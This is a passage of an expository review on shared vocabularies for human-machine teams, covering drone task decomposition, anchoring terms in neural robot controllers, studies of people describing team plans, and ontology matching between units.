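- **Smaller play tasks:** fly to the north-east corner, follow the fence to the north-west corner, and keep the camera on the ground outside.
- **Agent tasks:** go to a waypoint, and point the camera at a position.

How far the developer should break up the task depends on how much the drone can decide for itself.

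| What the drone can do by itself | Where the chain can stop | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to given coordinates | Single waypoints and camera positions | The whole route and a response to each problem |
| Follow a fence and avoid obstacles | "Patrol the north fence" | The timing and the constraints |
| Plan a watch with other drones | "Watch the perimeter" | Priorities and constraints |

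Haije and colleagues point out that a developer could continue until the machine needs almost no intelligence, but that this would waste the intelligence it has. For example, if smoke hides part of the fence, a drone with a fixed list of waypoints will film the smoke, while a drone whose task is to watch the fence could look for a better angle.

Stopping too early is also risky. If the chain ends at "patrol", the word means whatever the manufacturer's patrol function does, which might be flying the route with the camera facing forwards. A sensible rule is to stop at the highest level where someone has checked that the machine's task matches the team's.

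Breaking a task into steps can't make up for a missing skill. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a robot arm that chooses from a library of skills and fails whenever no skill or sequence of skills in it fits the task. If UAV3 can't detect people, no list of waypoints will make it report an intruder. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude more generally that a team can communicate only the information that developers can anchor in the machine.

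### Who decides what "safely" means

SAIL uses a table to translate "search the street safely" into a distance of at least one metre from any vehicle. Haije and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to write this table. That person decides what "safely" means for the machine, perhaps months before the mission and without meeting the operator.

The one-metre rule protects the robot and the parked cars but doesn't cover speed or pedestrians. Another developer, whose robot has a speed setting, might translate "safely" as "slower than walking pace". If the operator sends the same order to both robots, both will accept it, but one may speed past pedestrians while keeping its distance from every car, and the other may drive slowly within centimetres of the cars.

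This is false agreement, but extra axioms can't fix it as they could in Guarino's "service" example. Even if the team defined a safe search as one that harms nobody, both robots would behave as before, because a reasoner doesn't compare an anchor's code with the definition. Asking the robot whether it is searching safely may not help either. If the reply uses the same translation table, the software checks the distance setting and answers yes.

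The one-metre rule also depends on which objects the robot recognises as vehicles. Harnad objected that people who propose simply connecting symbols to the world underestimate how hard it is to pick out what the symbols refer to. If the robot's detector misses a parked trailer, the robot may scrape it while the software records that the robot followed the rule.

The developer and the operator can find some of these gaps by discussing concrete cases before the mission. For example, they can ask whether the robot may pass within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian or drive past a doorway at full speed. The translation of "safely" allows both, so the operator can ask for more constraints.

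### Why neural networks are harder to anchor

The flag and the map each stand for something a developer can name, but a neural network may have no single variable for a left turn. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that each element of a HATCL message corresponds to one entity, whereas a network represents an entity as a pattern of activity over many units. In 2019 they called the mapping between the two an open question.

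The question now matters for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues explain in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that one neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and one feature may involve many neurons. Changing a single neuron may therefore affect several concepts, or have little effect on the intended one.

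In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extracted features from several models' internal activity and switched them off one at a time. Switching off a feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, which suggests that the models store the same concept in several features.

They also tested prohibitions. When they told a model called π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy. The information was present in the network but did not produce the right behaviour, much as UAV3 parses a ban and then ignores it. Thirty trials is a small sample, but a working ban would keep the rate near zero. Grant and colleagues conclude that these models mostly act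 on what the camera shows and use the instruction when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad posed his problem only for symbolic AI. He hoped neural networks would help solve it by learning to recognise categories such as horses, which symbols could then name. Developers now have such networks, but they still must check whether a network has learned a category that matches the ontology's term.

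### Reading and steering a network's concepts

Recent research has made progress on reading concepts from a network and on steering its behaviour, which correspond roughly to information sharing and delegation. For reading, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer of a model called OpenVLA:

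ŷ = σ(W**h** + b)

Here **h** is a list of 4,096 numbers from inside the network, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts each result to a value between 0 and 1. Each value in ŷ corresponds to a statement such as `grasped(bowl_1)`. The probes pass these statements to a symbolic program, which could detect a contradiction such as a bowl being both on a plate and in a drawer.

Accuracy was above 90% in most layers, but Lu and colleagues caution that their ten simulated tasks were too similar. Only two bowls changed starting positions, and the robot always put a bowl on the same plate. Accuracy can also overstate how well probes detect rare events. If a statement is true only 5% of the time, a probe that always outputs "false" is right 95% of the time. The system monitored the robot but did not use the statements to control it.

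Steering changes the network's internal activity while the robot works. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found that activating neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow" could change a robot's height or speed. But Babu and colleagues found that strong, fixed steering reduced task success to as little as 1.8%. When a learned controller kept adjusting the steering, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials for height and 76% for speed. The model they used computes each movement from the current observation alone, so it can't compute the robot's speed in a single step. An anchor for "slowly" therefore has to measure the robot's movement over time.

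Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined reading with steering. A linear observer estimates a feature, such as how the robot will grasp a mug. If the estimate ξ̂ is below the desired minimum, a controller adds this change to the network's activity:

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

W holds the observer's learned weights. The formula gives the smallest change that brings the estimate up to the minimum. The table shows how often a real robot arm made the preferred choice in 50 trials per method.

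| Preferred choice | Unmodified model | Instruction in words | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a mug of coffee by the handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Of this work, these results come closest to a delegation anchor for a neural network. The effect is closer to that of the lowered values on the map than to that of the flag, since the robot still held the mug by the rim in about a quarter of trials. Even 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The formula guarantees only the observer's estimate, not the robot's behaviour, and Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety. The method also needs labelled examples for each new feature.

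A developer may also misidentify what a pattern of activity represents. Grant and colleagues recorded a network's activity while a real robot arm carried out a task, then replayed it after moving the block by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. A developer might have labelled that activity "pick up the block", but "go to this position" would have been more accurate. The developer would not see the difference in tests where the block always started in the same place.

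Other researchers build concepts into the system from the start. In *GRAIL* (2026), a system learns what relational terms mean by interacting with its environment, with some guidance from a language model. *ECoMEM* (2026) uses symbolic concepts to connect a robot's record of what it has perceived to its learned control policy. Developers could attach an ontology's terms to such concepts, but someone still has to check that the learned meanings are the ones the team intended.

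For the compound, developers should anchor terms outside the network wherever they can. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that directly limiting the robot's commanded movements worked well for geometric constraints such as a maximum height. A ban on flying above the village is also geometric, so ordinary code can check each commanded position against a boundary and block any movement that would cross it, whatever the network produces. "Suspicious contact" has no boundary that code can check. If UAV3 uses a neural network to recognise one, the anchor should pass on the network's confidence with the label, so that the commander knows the label is an estimate.

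## Making the shared terms understandable to people

A semantic anchor connects a shared term to the drone's software, but the commander has to understand the term from what they already know. TNO's vocabulary relies on the idea that people already think about others in terms of goals, plans and actions. There is a good philosophical argument for this idea, but only a few small experiments have tested whether it helps people work with machines.

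### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's current state. The design stance uses what its makers built it to do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

Suppose UAV3 leaves the fence and flies towards the command post. An engineer could explain this using the motor speeds or the routine that starts when the battery falls to 20%. A busy commander is more likely to think, "It knows its battery is low and wants to recharge." This explanation requires no knowledge of the software, and it lets the commander correctly predict that UAV3 will be away for a while.

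*A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) extends the argument to teams. People say that a football team is trying to win, or that a platoon doesn't know it is about to be attacked, although neither has a mind of its own. If people think about teams this way, a display of the team's goals and plans should be easy for them to follow.

Goals also help because an action on its own can be misleading. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) describes an operator and a software agent who monitor an airspace together. The agent proposes sending an aircraft to identify a possibly hostile contact. The operator sends the aircraft on patrol instead, because someone else has already targeted the contact. If the agent sees only the order, it may conclude that the contact is not hostile. Stating the reason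 with the order would prevent this.

However, Dennett's argument shows only that people readily ascribe goals to things, and they may ascribe the wrong ones. A drone rewarded only for the area it scans may leave a parked car as soon as it has filmed the surrounding ground. A commander who thinks the drone's goal is to protect the base would expect it to stay, and a message that gives "protect the base" as its goal would strengthen that mistaken expectation.

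### Team plans on a game screen

Evertsz and Thangarajah tested their idea in the strategy game StarCraft. Each participant controlled one of four marines escorting a messenger through a series of ambushes, while software controlled the other three. The marines formed a screen around the messenger, with the participant on the west side. One marine can usually beat one attacker but not two, so the north marine went to help when two enemies attacked from the east. The participant then had to move north-west to fill the gap.

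Before the game, eight participants studied diagrams of the team's strategy, roles and structure. During the game, they also saw a diagram of the current plan with their own tasks marked. The other eight had only a written description, with instructions to defend the west side and keep the team in view. If the messenger died, the game restarted at the next checkpoint, so everyone attempted all seven.

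| Checkpoint | With diagrams | Without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Stay out of the fight in the east | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Return to formation | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Fight the western attacker while moving east | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

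Evertsz and Thangarajah write that the diagrams "significantly" improved performance but report no significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the move to the north-west, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A more serious problem is that the two groups had different information. Only the participants who saw the diagrams learned during the attack that they should move north-west. The others didn't know that they had to fill the gap, and a line of text reading "Move north-west" might have helped them as much as the diagrams. The experiment is good evidence that timely instructions help, but it only weakly supports the claim that goals and plans are the best concepts for giving them.

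Six of the eight participants without diagrams ran east, although they were responsible for the west. They explained afterwards that they remembered this but thought the surprise attack had made the original strategy useless. Evertsz and Thangarajah believe that the other group stayed in place because they could see on the screen that the plan was still current. A commander could have the same doubt after an alarm, so a drone's messages should state whether it is still following its plan.

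At first the diagrams showed only general types, such as a defender who moves to a position, which were too abstract to use during play. Evertsz and Thangarajah therefore added specifics, such as which marine should defend. The same probably applies to a two-layer ontology, where *actor* and *plan* can organise the commander's screen but the commander needs to read "UAV3" and "north fence".

They also recommend using the names people in the field already use, showing goals as well as actions, and keeping plans to fewer than ten steps. This advice comes partly from their work on scenarios in which people and unmanned vehicles protect a base, and the experiment did not test it. All 16 participants had a background in computer science, so soldiers might find the diagrams harder to understand.

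### Naming habits that a team has developed

The plans in StarCraft existed before the game began, but teams also develop habits as they work. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication*, present a two-layer ontology for naming such habits. The upper layer has fixed concepts such as actor, task and object, while the lower layer stores particular patterns, which the team can add and revise as it goes.

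In one example, a person and a robot free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. In one pattern of teamwork, the person clears the small rocks and then waits while the robot clears the large ones. Ten master's students in AI-related programmes watched 14 video clips of such patterns and described each pattern by dragging blocks into two areas on a screen, one for the situation and one for what the team does.

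The students' descriptions generally made sense and matched the researchers' own at least in part. Their omissions and difficulties are more useful to a designer:

- They often recorded that the robot waited, but left out the person's waiting.
- Most of them described the person's and the robot's actions separately in at least some clips, which lost the coordination between the two.
- Several had trouble expressing that the person was directing the robot.
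- They wanted to record what triggered an action or resulted from it, but the ontology had no way to do this.

Van Zoelen and colleagues suggest adding parallel actions, and conditions that must hold before or after a task. The compound's ontology would need these too. Suppose whenever the commander sends UAV3 to look at the road, UAV2 moves over to cover UAV3's part of the fence. The commander might name this pattern "road cover" and want the drones to keep doing it. If the ontology can record only that both drones move, UAV2 might leave its part of the fence when UAV3 is still in place. A relation such as *triggers* would fix this, and it is general enough for the top ontology.

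The students watched recordings of other people's teamwork, and no robot used their descriptions. The study is therefore early evidence that people can describe a pattern with such an ontology. It did not test whether the person and the machine would understand the pattern the same way.

### Does the top layer itself help readers?

Verdonck, Gailly and De Cesare (2020), in *Comprehending 3D and 4D ontology-driven conceptual models*, tested whether the choice of foundational ontology affects how well people understand a model. Their 158 participants worked with models based on UFO or BORO. UFO treats a drone as wholly present at each moment and able to change its properties. BORO treats it as extended in time, so UAV3 on guard duty from six to nine is a temporal part of UAV3, much as its left wing is a spatial part.

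The choice of ontology led to significant differences in how people interpreted and understood the models, and considerable differences in how much effort this took. A developer therefore can't assume that the top layer won't affect the people who work on the layers below it. The effect on a commander is probably smaller, because an interface that hides the model can show the same sentence, such as "UAV3 is guarding the north fence until nine", under either ontology.

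*Can Ontologies Systematically Help in the Design* comes closer to comparing general and specific vocabularies. It reports an experiment in which people interpreted models of organisations, some in a generic notation and others in a special notation based on an ontology of organisational structures. The researchers expected people to answer faster and more accurately with the special notation, but the results partly confirmed and partly contradicted this.

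None of these studies compares a layered vocabulary with a purely domain-specific one, so there is no direct evidence that the top layer makes messages easier for people to understand. A commander might understand "UAV3 patrols north fence until 21:00" just as well if it came from software that has no general concept of action. A direct test would give two groups the same mission and information, but only one group's messages would use terms organised under shared top concepts.

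### From ontology statements to sentences

An ontology stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as ⟨UAV3, performs, north patrol⟩. Software can turn a triple into a sentence by replacing each part with a readable label. Explaining why one patrol went better than another may take hundreds of triples, which would be exhausting to read one by one.

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, used a language model to shorten such explanations. A robot arm helped a person inspect trays of 12 computer-drive cases for damage. The researchers recorded 18 runs, all with the same person. For each run they stored the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", which was the number of cases the robot was unsure about and left to the person. Software then produced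 the explanations in four steps:

1. It labelled each value typical or atypical. For each property, typical values are those in the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the runs, which here means 13 of the 18. A run is typical only if all three of its values are.
2. It applied logical rules to compare the runs, producing statements such as "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y". These statements use an ontology that extends DUL.
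3. It selected the statements about two runs, at one of three levels of detail, and joined them with words such as "and" and "while".
4. It gave this text to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model, with instructions to make it shorter and easier while keeping the meaning.

The 18 runs make 153 possible pairs. These are the averages before and after the language model rewrote the text:

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity to the original |
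|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At a normal speaking pace, the most detailed explanation would take about 12 minutes to hear before rewriting and less than a minute after. When asked for an even shorter version, the model roughly halved the length of the most detailed explanations, and their similarity to the original fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

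The readability score is the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

It rewards short words and short sentences, whether or not the reader can tell what they mean. In one rewritten explanation, Plan X "costs 0" and Plan Y costs 3. The cost is how often the robot was unsure, but a reader would probably think of money or energy. The explanation also gives Plan X's duration as 28.20 "time units", because the original didn't give the unit. A factory worker could read these sentences easily but would still need to ask what the numbers mean.

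More dangerously, the similarity score can be high even when the model has changed the meaning. The score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out very common words. Word order has no effect, so "UAV3 is faster than UAV2" and "UAV2 is faster than UAV3" get a perfect score of 1. The researchers used the software library scikit-learn, whose built-in list of common English words includes "not". With that list, "UAV3 must not cross the village" also scores 1 against "UAV3 must cross the village".

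Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also read through the explanations and found one very bad case, in which the model cut a text from 4,876 words to 941 but the readability score fell from −18 to −147. They recommend that users inspect the output for their own task.

They did not test whether people understood the explanations, and they say a user study is still needed. Each explanation also took about 10 to 20 seconds to generate, which is fine for a review after the mission but too slow for telling the commander about an intruder. For an alarm, a fixed sentence with blanks for the drone, place and contact would be faster, and the software could not accidentally drop the word "not".

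### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman doubts that designers can make messages understandable by choosing good concepts in advance, as all this work assumes. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she criticises The Coordinator, a message system for organisations based on the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Its users had to label each message as a request, a promise or another type of speech act, and the system then tracked what people had committed to and by when.

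Part of her objection concerns meaning. Researchers who study recorded conversations have found that speakers adjust what they are saying in response to their listeners, even mid-utterance. What a speaker means therefore depends partly on how others respond, so a label chosen before the message is sent may record an intention that the speaker has not yet settled on.

The other part is that whoever sets the categories gains some control over the people who have to use them, and the labelled messages become a record for holding those people to account. Suchman contrasts this with American teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders", a category they made up themselves and could apply by their own standards. She also cites reports that people used the parts of The Coordinator that suited them and ignored the rest.

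Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replies that the categories are a tool for coordinating work and were never meant as a full account of human behaviour. He compares them to bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small shop by putting money into his pocket and taking it out again, but he needed systematic records once the business grew. Similarly, people who work far apart and can't sort out every ambiguity in person need a standard way to record requests and promises.

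Winograd concedes that explicit categories suit some kinds of work better than others. They succeeded more with engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agrees that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that no set captures everything that matters to them. His examples draw on his experience helping to develop the approach, and he gives no measurements that would test it.

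In her response, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) clarifies that she doesn't reject general categories as such, but asks who defines them and whose interests they serve. This is close to Winograd's concession about design, although she still considers the basic premises of his approach incompatible with hers.

Suppose the commander at the compound asks, "UAV3, can you see the north gate?" Before HATCL can send the message, the software must choose a performative, which labels the type of message. If it chooses *query*, UAV3 answers no and stays at the west fence. If it chooses *request*, UAV3 flies to the gate and leaves the west fence unguarded.

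The commander may not have decided which they want. If UAV3 answers, "Not from here, but I could be there in forty seconds," the commander might say "Go" or "Never mind." The answer helps determine what the question was for, as Suchman's account predicts. A sensible design would treat such questions as queries and let the drone offer to act.

By contrast, several drones and the next shift's commander need to know that the ban on flying above the village exists, who accepted it and when it ends. They can't rely on someone's memory of a conversation, so Winograd's case for explicit records is strong here.

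Suchman's point about power applies to those records too. Suppose an intruder gets in, and the log shows an automatic "Understood" from the commander's screen at 18:04. The commander would then be blamed for ignoring a warning they may never have seen. The software should record "displayed" and "confirmed by the commander" separately, and the soldiers who will be held accountable based on the log should help decide what each reply means.

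### How people and robots settle on words

The problem with "Can you see the north gate?" also arises with real robots. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 people working with a robot that either understood their requests or misread them in plausible ways, such as taking "Can you…?" as a question about its abilities. The robot either confirmed what it was about to do or acted without asking. Each participant did a low-stakes task, stocking a grocery shelf, and a simulated high-stakes one, preparing an injection for a critically ill patient.

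Participants felt that they and the robot understood each other when it interpreted them correctly, and confirmation did not significantly change this. They found that the robot took the least effort to work with when it acted correctly without confirming, but they had to notice and repair any errors it made this way themselves. In the interviews, they were more willing to accept extra confirmation when a mistake could have serious consequences.

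The study can't separate the effect of confirming from the effect of wording, because the robot that confirmed used precise descriptions of objects, while the one that didn't repeated the participant's own words. The study also had only eight people in each condition. Several of the estimates for participants' effort have an identical, tiny standard error, which may mean the statistical model did not fit properly, so the interviews are probably the more reliable evidence on effort.

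Wording matters because people who work together develop their own names for things. Researchers study this by having one person describe abstract shapes while a partner picks them out. *TRACE* (2026) cites a comparison in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds as they settled on names. Pairs of AI models didn't develop shared names in a comparable way. The models were from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better.

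A commander and a drone are more like a mixed pair, made up of a person and an AI model. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which partners took turns describing shapes for 50 rounds. Pairs of people improved and, unlike in the previous experiment, so did pairs of AI models, but mixed pairs did poorly. Instructing the model to use short, humanlike descriptions did not solve the problem. Neither experiment gives a designer reason to expect that a person and a model will settle on good names without help.

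Repeating a partner's words is not enough either. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), AI agents shared almost six times as many expressions per pair as people did, largely because they used about 59 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, compared with about 7 for people. Two agents that mention every feature of a shape will repeat each other's words without having agreed on a name for it.

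Machines can learn some of the names people use for things. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) presents a program that needed 65% fewer utterances than people to settle on shared names. But the program matched a single description to the right shape only about 42% of the time. A drone with that accuracy would have to check most new names with the commander.

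People also adapt their wording to their partners. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports experiments by Zhang and Cai in which Mandarin speakers described pictures to a partner who called a doctor "the white coat". The speakers reused such expressions more often with a child or a non-native speaker than with a native adult. Earlier studies found a similar effect with computers that people believed were limited. A commander who considers the drones simple may therefore adopt their terms, while one who considers them clever may speak more freely and expect them to understand.

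Wray and colleagues think a personal vocabulary for each operator would bring negligible benefit in air defence, where trained operators use a controlled language. This is plausible for standard tasks, but a temporary base has many places with no standard name. If the commander calls a hole in the fence "the dog gate", the software can store the phrase in the domain ontology as a label for that place, along with who uses it. UAV3 could then report movement "at the dog gate" to this commander and "at the hole in the north fence" to the next one. The first time a commander uses such a name in an order, the drone should confirm the location if a mistake could send it over the village, but it doesn't need to ask if it only has to turn its camera.

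## Linking teams that use different domain ontologies

When a second unit arrives, its whole domain ontology may be unfamiliar to the first. Suppose a warehouse collapses near the compound that the drone unit patrols, and a unit of rescue robots comes to look for survivors. The rescue unit's ontology covers victims, gas leaks and rescuers, while the drone unit's covers patrols, suspicious contacts and no-fly zones. Before the two units can divide up the work, someone or something has to find out which of their terms correspond. Computer scientists call this task ontology matching, and they call the resulting set of paired concepts an alignment.

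Situations like this are the usual argument for a shared top layer, because each unit can link its terms to the top ontology instead of to every other unit's terms.

### Counting the links

If n teams each link their ontology directly to every other team's, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, one for each pair. If they link only to a shared top ontology, they need n links.

| Units | Direct links | Links through a shared top |
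|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

Connecting just the drones and the rescue robots through the shared top layer takes two links instead of one. The shared layer starts to save work at four units, and eight units need 8 links instead of 28. Adding a ninth unit would then take one new link instead of eight.

The drawback is that a term now has to pass through two links. If each link is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, the path is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a concept that all eight units use, about three of the 28 pairs of units would misunderstand each other with direct links, and about five with a shared top layer. Even 0.9 may be optimistic, since on average only 51% of BFO experts chose the same class as the researchers.

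The units can spend some of the time they save on making each link more accurate. With 8 links instead of 28, they have up to three and a half times as long for each one. If that raises the accuracy of each link to 95%, the two-link path is correct about 90% of the time, as often as the original direct link.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the rescue unit links "victim" to the wrong top concept, it misleads all seven other units, but correcting that link fixes the problem for all of them. If an unclear definition leads two units to make the same mistake, they may still understand each other.

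### A shared superclass is not a translation

The count of links is correct only if the top ontology has a suitable concept for each term. Suppose both units have a class called "search", placed under *action*. In the drone unit, a search is a flight that ends when the camera has covered all the ground in an area, while in the rescue unit, a robot enters a building and checks every room. The rescue unit asks the drones to search the warehouse. The drones fly over the roof and report that the search is complete, so the rescuers may move on while people are still inside.

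The shared parent answers only some questions about the two kinds of search:

| Question | What software can infer from the shared parent |
|---|---|
| Can an actor perform either search? | Yes |
| Can either search be part of a plan? | Yes |
| Can either search be an actor? | No, if the top ontology separates actors from actions |
| Do the two terms mean the same? | Nothing |
| Is every rescue search also a drone search? | Nothing |
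| If a drone has finished its search, has the building been checked? | Nothing |

Two classes that are both kinds of action could be equivalent, overlap, or have no members in common, or one could include the other.

Translating a term into a more general one is safe but loses detail. In *Ontology Negotiation*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues give the example of a travel agent's software that uses the concept "vehicle" and a car-rental service that uses "road vehicle". If the rental service describes something as a road vehicle, the travel agent can record it as a vehicle. They call this communication sound because the receiver's interpretation follows from what the sender meant. The reverse would not be sound, since a vehicle could be a boat. Similarly, the drones could always tell the rescue unit that UAV3 is performing an action, which would be true but so general that it would be almost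 useless.

The units can do better by defining their terms with shared relations and more specific shared concepts. Suppose each search takes place in one location, drone searches are always outdoors, and rescue searches are always indoors. A reasoner can then infer that no event is both a drone search and a rescue search, so the software can reject the drones' report as an answer to the rescue unit's request.

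### Matching through large upper ontologies

Mascardi, Locoro and Rosso, in *Automatic Ontology Matching Via Upper Ontologies*, tested whether a program finds better alignments when it goes through an upper ontology. They collected 17 ontologies from the web, with between 15 and 349 concepts each, and matched them in ten pairs, such as restaurants with food and résumés with health-care roles. For each pair they wrote the correct alignment by hand. They compared these methods:

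- **Direct:** the program compares the names of concepts, using three measures of how similar the spelling is and a dictionary database for synonyms. Each match gets a confidence between 0 and 1, and the program drops those below 0.5.
- **Through an upper ontology:** the program matches both ontologies to the upper one in the same way, then pairs concepts that match the same upper concept. It multiplies the two confidences, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81.
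- **Structural:** the program also accepts pairs that are related through a more general concept. In the version that uses an upper ontology, two confidences of 0.9 give about 0.41 if one upper concept is above the other, and about 0.20 if they only share a superclass.
- **Mixed:** the program combines the structural results from direct matching and from the upper ontology.

Precision is the share of the program's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct matches that it finds. If A is the program's alignment and R is the correct one:

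precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|, recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with direct matching. SUMO-OWL is a reduced version of SUMO, and OpenCyc is the open version of Cyc, a very large ontology of everyday knowledge.

| Method and upper ontology | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, SUMO-OWL | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Simple, OpenCyc | +16.0 | −1.8 |
| Simple, DOLCE | −13.1 | −2.5 |
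| Structural, SUMO-OWL | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| Structural, OpenCyc | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Structural, DOLCE | −14.0 | −2.1 |
| Mixed, SUMO-OWL | −7.7 | +6.6 |
| Mixed, OpenCyc | −7.4 | +7.1 |
| Mixed, DOLCE | −14.0 | +2.5 |

The rise in precision with the simple method is consistent with the 81% calculation, because that calculation assumes every term gets a link, whereas this program leaves a term out if it finds no good match. Two names that look alike by chance are less likely to match the same upper concept as well, so the second link probably filters out some mistakes. The structural method finds more correct pairs, but also more wrong ones, because concepts that share a superclass often mean different things.

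All the methods did badly. Even the program with the best recall in each test averaged only 16%, missing about five of every six correct matches. The simple method had the best precision in seven tests, averaging 57% across them. These programs date from around 2009, and newer ones may do much better, but the results suggest that two units should not rely on an automatic alignment that no one has checked.

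The larger upper ontologies helped because they contained more of the concepts that needed matching. *Exploiting DOLCE, SUMO, and OpenCyc to Boost the Ontology Matching Process* (Mascardi, Locoro and Rosso, 2008) lists 242 concepts for DOLCE, 4,393 for SUMO with its domain ontologies, and 26,965 for OpenCyc. DOLCE contained 3% of the word stems in the restaurant ontology, SUMO-OWL 48% and OpenCyc 91%. In another test, the program used SUMO-OWL to match "School" with "Educational structure", a pair it had missed when comparing spellings and synonyms.

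Results depended on more than coverage. OpenCyc had about 90% of the stems in the travel and vacation ontologies, but direct matching still did better on that pair. Larger ontologies can also take longer to match. Matching one ontology to OpenCyc took from five minutes to more than six hours, compared with at most 20 minutes for SUMO-OWL, although developers can save and reuse the result.

Mascardi and colleagues point out that SUMO-OWL and OpenCyc are not purely upper ontologies, since they include many concepts from particular fields. A top layer for the compound with only *actor*, *plan*, *goal*, *action*, *place* and *capability* would lack such concepts and be an even poorer bridge than DOLCE. The eight units would need only eight links, but most of their terms would have nothing specific to link to. The units also need a shared middle layer with concepts such as *indoor search*, *victim*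 and *ground vehicle*.

The program would not have caught the misunderstanding about the warehouse either, because it gives two concepts with the same name a confidence of 1 and would have matched the two kinds of search. Identical names always had the same meaning in the ten tests, but they may not when two units have different jobs.

### Recognising an unknown kind of message

The units may also use different types of message. HATCL lets developers add performatives, so the rescue unit could send one that the drones' software has never seen. CommOnt, an ontology from the University of the Basque Country, applies the idea of layers to the messages themselves. Bagüés, Bermúdez and colleagues (2004), in *A New Mechanism for the Interoperability of Data Systems*, describe its three layers:

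- The top layer has general types of speech act, such as assertives, which state that something is true, and directives, which try to get the receiver to do something.
- The middle layer has the message types of two standard agent languages, FIPA-ACL and KQML.
- The bottom layer has the message types of a particular system, such as Aingeru, which monitors elderly people at home and elsewhere.

For example, Aingeru has a message type for changing a patient's medicines. Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism for Discovering Semantic Relationships among Agent Communication Protocols*, define it as a kind of request, and a request is a kind of directive:

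A-MedicineModify ⊑ Request ⊑ Directive

Another hospital's software can therefore identify the message as a request for action, even without an entry for A-MedicineModify. The middle layer also records which types from the two standards are equivalent, such as KQML "ask-if" and FIPA "query-if".

Bagüés and colleagues show how agents can communicate even when one only partly understands the other's message. Agent F uses FIPA-ACL and agent K uses KQML. F requests that K inform it whether a mailbox is empty. K's software can't match this message to any KQML type, but infers that it is a directive. K then sends F a list of the directives it can handle, instead of replying "not understood". F learns from the list that it can ask K directly whether something is empty. It sends a "query-if" message, which K recognises as an "ask-if" and can answer.

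Knowing the general type does not settle everything. If the drones recognise a message from the rescue unit as a directive, they still don't know whether they may refuse it. Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Satisfactory Conversion of Messages among Agent-based Information Systems*, acknowledge that two message types can be correctly linked in the ontology and still have different effects. They therefore propose a test. Let Φ₁ be everything that is true after the original message, according to the sender's system, and Φ₂ everything that is true after the converted message, according to the receiver's. The conversion is satisfactory if Φ₂ contains no contradiction and Φ₁ follows from it:

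Φ₂ ⊨ Φ₁

Suppose a request in the rescue unit obliges the receiver to reply and, once the unit has found a victim, also to keep its aircraft away from the site. In the drone unit, a request only obliges the receiver to reply. Converting one kind of request into the other is satisfactory only until the rescue unit finds a victim. Berges and colleagues work through an abstract case with the same structure and accept that a conversion can be right in one context and wrong in another.

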